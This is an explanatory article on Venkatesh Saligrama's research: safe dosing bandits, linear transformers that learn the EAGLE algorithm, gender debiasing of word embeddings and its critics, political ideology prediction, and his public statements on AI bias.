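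In a simulation with nine doses and nine constraints, S-COLTS broke no constraints in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. An earlier method, SAFE-LTS, also broke none, but it took 97 minutes, compared with 19 for S-COLTS. Gangrade and Saligrama used about a tenth of the noise their proofs require, because less noise usually means less regret. The safety guarantee still applies at that noise level, but the regret bound does not.

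Patients also differ, so a dose that is safe for one may harm another. The guarantees for S-COLTS extend most easily to such varied patients if a single action is safe for everybody. Gangrade and Saligrama call that assumption unrealistic and leave the general case open.

### When the average is safe and the patient is not

Even "zero violation" refers to an action's mean effect. Suppose the limit on toxicity is 1 and a dose has a mean toxicity of 0.8. If toxicity across patients follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 2% of patients exceed the limit. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 34% do. S-COLTS would treat the dose as safe in both cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that actions with a safe mean could still harm individuals, and relied on extreme reactions being rare.

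*Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), also from Boston University, studies treatments in which a higher dose raises both the average toxicity and its spread. It requires each patient's actual toxicity to stay under the limit with a chosen probability. In the second case above, a 95% requirement cuts the permitted dose to about half its original strength. The method still has regret of about d√T, and in experiments it exceeded the limit much less often than methods that constrain only the mean.

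However, the method needs more information, since the user must know how the effect grows with the dose and have an upper bound on how much patients vary. It also adjusts only one dose. A 95% requirement allows up to 50 expected breaches among 1,000 patients, so a trial of a drug with fatal side effects would need a much stricter requirement.

### What a small transformer learned

Gangrade and Saligrama have also studied in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few worked examples supplied by the user. These models are transformers, networks whose layers repeatedly combine information from different parts of the input. It is hard to tell from their weights what method they use.

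In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained a much simpler transformer, with only linear attention layers, to fill in the missing corner of a table of numbers. For example, if the top row is 2 and 6, the bottom row starts with 3, and the rows are proportional, the missing number is 9. Their tables had 20 rows and 20 columns, a hidden 2 × 2 corner, and more complicated relations between the rows. They trained the network only on the incomplete tables and the right answers. One version had no restrictions, one had narrow layers that limited its computation, and one had its data split among several simulated machines.

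The researchers then simplified the trained weights until they could identify the procedure. All three versions had learned essentially the same two-step rule, which the researchers named EAGLE. Each layer first evens out the visible part of the table by shrinking the directions in which it stretches vectors most. The layer then uses the result to improve its guess for the missing corner. If the largest stretch is 10 times the smallest, one step of the version they analyse reduces the ratio to about 6.7 and the next to 4.5. Once the ratio is close to 1, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step.

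Other researchers had found the same rule in 2023 for a single missing number and interpreted it as a form of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model's parameters in small steps. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) gave a similar account of related networks. Lutz and colleagues object that their network is never given any parameters to improve, and that the evening-out step resembles a classical method for inverting matrices. The main new finding in their paper is that one rule appears under three different restrictions.

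EAGLE is most attractive as a numerical method when the data are spread over several machines, where gradient descent needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds of communication. On a single machine, one step of EAGLE takes about as much computation as solving the whole problem directly. The convergence proof also uses smaller step sizes than those the network learned.

The experiment does not show that language models learn in context this way, because their layers are not linear and they train on text rather than tables of related numbers. Lutz and colleagues tried one training procedure and left non-linear networks as an open question.

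### Reward learning in the brain

In his newest project, a Focused Research Program at the Hariri Institute, Saligrama is looking for the rules by which animals learn. He leads it with Mark Howe, a neuroscientist at Boston University, and it has $90,000 in seed funding, according to Kleber in *Hariri Institute recognizes ECE researchers*. Saligrama says the aim is to "use AI to uncover how the brain learns" and to use the brain's learning circuits as a testbed for AI that is more adaptable and easier to interpret.

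The team will study how two chemical messengers, dopamine and acetylcholine, interact in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is important for learning from reward. It plans to model these signals, relate them to behaviour and work out the learning rules behind them. The Hariri Institute says the programme will combine recordings of the signals with voltage imaging, which tracks the electrical activity of cells, and then test the proposed rules by experiment. The results could help in designing safe ways to alter brain activity.

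The project's full title ends with "Safe Perturbation Design", and both Gangrade and Pacchiano are on the team. Their earlier work will probably be useful, because choosing how to stimulate a brain without knowing in advance which stimulation is harmful closely resembles a safe bandit problem. The project is still a plan and has no findings yet.

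## Gender stereotypes in word embeddings and his public statements on AI

Tolga Bolukbasi, who worked with Saligrama on faster image recognition, was also first author of the paper that made them both known outside engineering, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang et al., 2016). The paper reported gender stereotypes in a popular word embedding and proposed a way to remove them.

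Three of the five authors, Kai-Wei Chang, James Zou and Adam Kalai, were at Microsoft Research New England in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Bolukbasi was at Boston University. Saligrama listed both addresses, so he was probably the link between the two groups. Kalai described the origins of the work in the Social Media Collective's *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016). He credited three social scientists, Nancy Baym, Tarleton Gillespie and Mary Gray, with inspiring the team to look harder at embeddings. He did not explain how the authors met or who did which part, so Saligrama's share of the work is unclear.

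### Analogies and stereotypes

The embedding in the 2016 paper represents each of 3 million words and phrases as a vector, or list, of 300 numbers, which a program computed from Google News articles.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's often captures a relationship between the two words. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for gender, with positive values for female, and the second for royalty. If "man" is (−1, 0), "woman" is (1, 0) and "king" is (−1, 1), then king − man + woman is (1, 1), which is where "queen" should be. In a real embedding no single number stands for gender or royalty, but the arithmetic still often works. It also gives "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?"

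That example is weaker evidence than it looks. Programs that solve analogies this way cannot return the word they started from, because it would often be the nearest match. "Homemaker" was the best match only after the program had excluded "computer programmer".

The results for occupations are more convincing. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on a line running from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the "he" end. Ten American crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The correlation between their judgments and the occupations' positions on the line was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The order was similar in a second embedding, made from web pages by a different method, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern was not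 unique to Google News.

An embedding draws on all the words that appear around "nurse", and these place it closer to the female words. Counting phrases would not have shown this association, because writers tend to mention what is unusual, which makes "male nurse" several times more common than "female nurse".

Saligrama and his co-authors worried that programs using embeddings would amplify stereotypes. They imagined a search engine ranking two computer science students' web pages that were identical except for the names John and Mary. John's page would come first because the embedding places "John" closer to computing terms. They did not measure this effect in a working search engine.

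Saligrama and his co-authors credited Ben Schmidt, who had already found gender bias in word embeddings independently and proposed removing gender from them altogether. Their own method removed gender more selectively, keeping it in words such as "mother" and "brother".

### Removing the gender direction

The method begins with ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", and "Mary" and "John". Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten vectors that should point the same way, but they do so only roughly, partly because some words have other meanings, as in "man a station" or "grandfather a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, and they treated it as the gender direction.

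They then had to decide which words should be neutral. Using dictionary definitions and their own judgement, they listed 218 words that are specific to one gender. A classifier trained on that list picked out 6,449 such words among the full 3 million, and they treated the rest as neutral. The classifier's F-score was only 0.63, where 1 means no missed words and no false alarms, so some words probably ended up in the wrong group.

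The next step, neutralising, removes the gender component from every neutral word. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for everything else, and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). Removing gender leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1).

After neutralising, "nurse" may still be closer to one word of a pair than to the other, because the words in a pair differ in more than gender. The similarity of two vectors here is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8). The neutralised "nurse" is (0, 1), so its similarity is 0.6 to "she" and 0.8 to "he". The last step, equalising, gives "she" and "he" the average of their non-gender parts, 0.7, and gender parts of equal size and opposite sign. The two words become roughly (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7), and "nurse"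 has a similarity of 0.7 to each.

Equalising also destroys some useful differences. "Grandfather" has a legal meaning that "grandmother" lacks, and a program that predicts the next word in a sentence needs that distinction. Saligrama and his co-authors therefore offered a softer version, which kept the vectors closer to the originals but was less effective at removing stereotypes.

To test the full method, they had a program generate 150 pairs of words related in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers to judge each pair. A pair counted as stereotyped if at least five workers said it was. With the method applied, the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19% (29 pairs) to 6%. The number of pairs that workers considered appropriate stayed about the same, and the program still matched "ovarian cancer" with "prostate cancer". For "he is to doctor as she is to what?", the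 answer changed from "nurse" to "physician".

The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests. Its scores on two tests of whether related words have similar vectors went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and its score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. This is unsurprising because the method changes most words very little. Across 327 occupations, the average size of the gender component was 0.08, on a scale where 1 would mean that a word expressed only gender. The average would be about 0.05 for 300-number vectors pointing in random directions.

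### What the method left behind

Such a small change also leaves most stereotyped associations in place. Apart from the effect of rescaling, removing the gender direction changes the similarity of two words by the product of their gender components, which for two average occupations is 0.08 × 0.08, or less than 0.01. If "nurse" was close to "receptionist" before, it will still be close afterwards.

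Bolukbasi and colleagues recognised that gender could affect the similarity of two neutral words, and called this indirect bias. They measured it as

(similarity before removal − similarity after removal) / similarity before removal

In a simplified example with coordinates for gender, office work and sport, "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "softball" is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.36, all of it from gender, so it falls to zero when the gender component is removed. In the real embedding, gender accounted for 67% of this pair's similarity. After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations most associated with softball as opposed to football, though "bookkeeper" still was. Saligrama and his co-authors called the improvement promising but hard to quantify, because nobody knows how much of any similarity is really due to gender.

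Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender bias that remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 99.9% of the time with the original vectors and 92.5% of the time with the debiased vectors, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

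They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender bias of 88.9% of the treated words, compared with 98.3% of the untreated ones. A different method, which concentrates gender in one coordinate during training so that users can drop that coordinate, left less bias detectable in the clustering test (85.6%) but much more in the classifier test (96.5%).

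These experiments used the most biased words, so the percentages do not apply to the whole vocabulary. The classifier also picked up associations that are not stereotypes. For example, the most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which a good embedding should place near each other regardless of how it handles gender.

Even so, the objection is serious for the uses that worried Saligrama and his co-authors in 2016. A program that screens job applications can treat women unfairly even if it never sees the word "she". It can learn from past decisions to mark down a few words common in women's applications, and then mark down words near them in the embedding. Gonen and Goldberg thought this was more likely to cause discrimination than the analogies, which they called "party tricks".

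Their results also contradict Kalai's 2016 claim that it took only "a touch of a button" to remove all gender associations between professions, names and sports. In the treated embedding, women's names were still more closely associated with family and arts words, and men's names with career and mathematics words. The evidence for a similar split between arts and science was much weaker (p = 0.047).

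However, the method does remove bias as the authors defined it. They proved that after equalising, every neutral word is exactly as close to one member of each chosen pair as to the other. Gonen and Goldberg called it "a perfect solution to the problem of removing the gender direction", but objected to treating that direction as the whole of gender bias rather than only an indicator of it.

### Later use and language models

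Chang's website describes the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues as one of the ten most cited from the 2016 NeurIPS conference. Zou told the trade publication DataIQ that Google, Twitter, Microsoft and Facebook were using debiased embeddings, though this is a co-author's claim and does not show how well the embeddings worked.

The method does not transfer directly to large language models. These models also begin with a table of word vectors, but each layer adjusts the vectors to fit the surrounding text, so "nurse" gets different vectors in "the nurse took my temperature" and "she nursed a grievance". Later layers can also bring back an association that someone has removed from the table. An engineer could remove a gender direction inside the model instead, but Gonen and Goldberg's objection would still apply if other directions carried the same information.

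Saligrama encountered a related difficulty in his work on political text. The main method in *Ideology Prediction from Scarce and Biased Supervision* (Chen, Walker and Saligrama, 2023) starts from neutral vectors for single words. These are hard to get from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models in which a word's vector depends on the words around it, so the method uses an older embedding with one fixed vector per word.

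### Predicting political ideology

This Chen is Chen Chen of the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, not the co-author of the safe-bandit papers. The 2023 paper is about inferring whether people are liberal or conservative from their speeches and posts. Few people online state their politics, and those who do tend to hold strong views. A model trained on them may do badly on moderates, who are the majority.

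This is statistical bias, a systematic error in an estimate. The 2016 paper was about social bias, the unequal or stereotyped treatment of groups. Either can occur without the other. Suppose 400 people in a town of 1,000 oppose a law, but only 150 people state their views, 100 of them opponents. An estimate from those views would put opposition at 67% instead of 40%, though nobody has treated anyone unfairly. Conversely, an embedding could perfectly reflect the proportion of women among nurses and still lead a hiring program to reject male applicants. Kalai blurred the distinction in 2016 when he referred to "the statistical bias that most programmers are male", which is a fact about the profession, not an error in measuring it.

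Chen and colleagues represent each document as a vector and split it into parts:

document = context + position + noise

The context is the neutral subject matter, such as guns or taxes, and the position is the author's stance on it. In this work, Saligrama and his colleagues removed the context and predicted ideology from what remained. In 2016, he and his co-authors had instead removed the socially loaded part of a vector and kept the rest.

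A neural network learns the split by trying to rebuild each document from its parts. The context must be a mix of a limited number of themes, which start out as groups of neutral words. Rebuilding a document doesn't require knowing its author's politics, so the network can also learn from unlabelled documents. The few labelled ones teach it which positions are liberal and which are conservative.

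Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 220,000 speeches from the US Congress and on posts from an online forum about gun control. To simulate the shortage of labels, they hid most of them, either at random or starting with the least extreme authors. An ordinary eight-layer network predicted a speaker's party with 93.2% accuracy when it had 80% of the labels, chosen at random. With 5%, its accuracy fell to 55.0%, little better than guessing. The researchers found that their method remained highly accurate with 3% of the labels chosen at random, or with 5% taken from the most extreme authors. On the gun forum, it beat the best earlier method by up to 19%.

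Hiding labels let the researchers check the predictions, but people who keep their politics private may write differently from those who don't. The method assumes that positions form two groups, which suits American politics better than a country with many parties, although the researchers say it can handle more than two. It also raises a privacy problem, because its purpose is to infer the views of people who have chosen not to state them.

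### What Saligrama has said in public

Kalai did most of the public speaking about the embedding paper when it first attracted attention. His article appeared on 6 August 2016, and National Public Radio (NPR) ran a story six days later. The NPR text, republished by KPBS as *He's Brilliant, She's Lovely* (2016), mentions Boston University but not Saligrama, and quotes only Kalai. He said that computer scientists should not decide which biases are good or bad, and that the team was offering a technique, not the treated embeddings.

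Kalai's position differs somewhat from the paper, in which all five authors, including Saligrama, recommended erring "on the side of neutrality" and using "the debiased embeddings provided here as much as possible". They allowed that the original embeddings might contain useful statistics for some purposes, but thought the risk of amplifying discrimination mattered more. They also answered the argument that people should fix society instead of its word embeddings, saying that less biased software could help in a small way to reduce bias in society and should at least not make it worse. This joint recommendation is the closest Saligrama has come to publishing advice on how people should use AI.

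Saligrama discussed the algorithm in Boston University's *Is Your Computer Sexist?* The article is undated but probably appeared in November or early December 2016, since it refers to a president-elect and to a conference due that December. He said that the algorithm was "pretty agnostic" and picked up which words occur together. He attributed the bias to the documents and said that the machine could still produce biased results: "The machine is also going to learn biases that exist in the world".

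This explains well where the stereotypes came from, but it leaves out the paper's other concern, that the way people use an embedding can make those stereotypes worse.

Saligrama said that removing the biases "sounds like an ugly problem" because there are so many words. He explained that the team had not needed to correct the dictionary by hand because a computer given some biased words can predict which others are likely to be biased. Boston University reported that he and Bolukbasi had begun to look at racial bias in news articles and hoped to study other languages. Saligrama said they did not yet know whether some languages were more biased than others.

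In a later profile, Boston University credits Saligrama with a strong focus on "ethical and socially responsible innovation" and says that The New York Times and NPR have covered his research on AI bias. The profile gives no title or date for the Times coverage, so it is unclear whether the newspaper quoted him. Saligrama used *AI and Bias* as a heading for an earlier version of his university website, but the heading does not show what position he takes on the subject.

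Saligrama appears to have made no public statement on AI regulation, the risks of advanced AI, or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His research does not reveal his views on these subjects either. For example, safe bandit algorithms stay within limits that someone has already chosen, and people who disagree about advanced AI could all find them useful.
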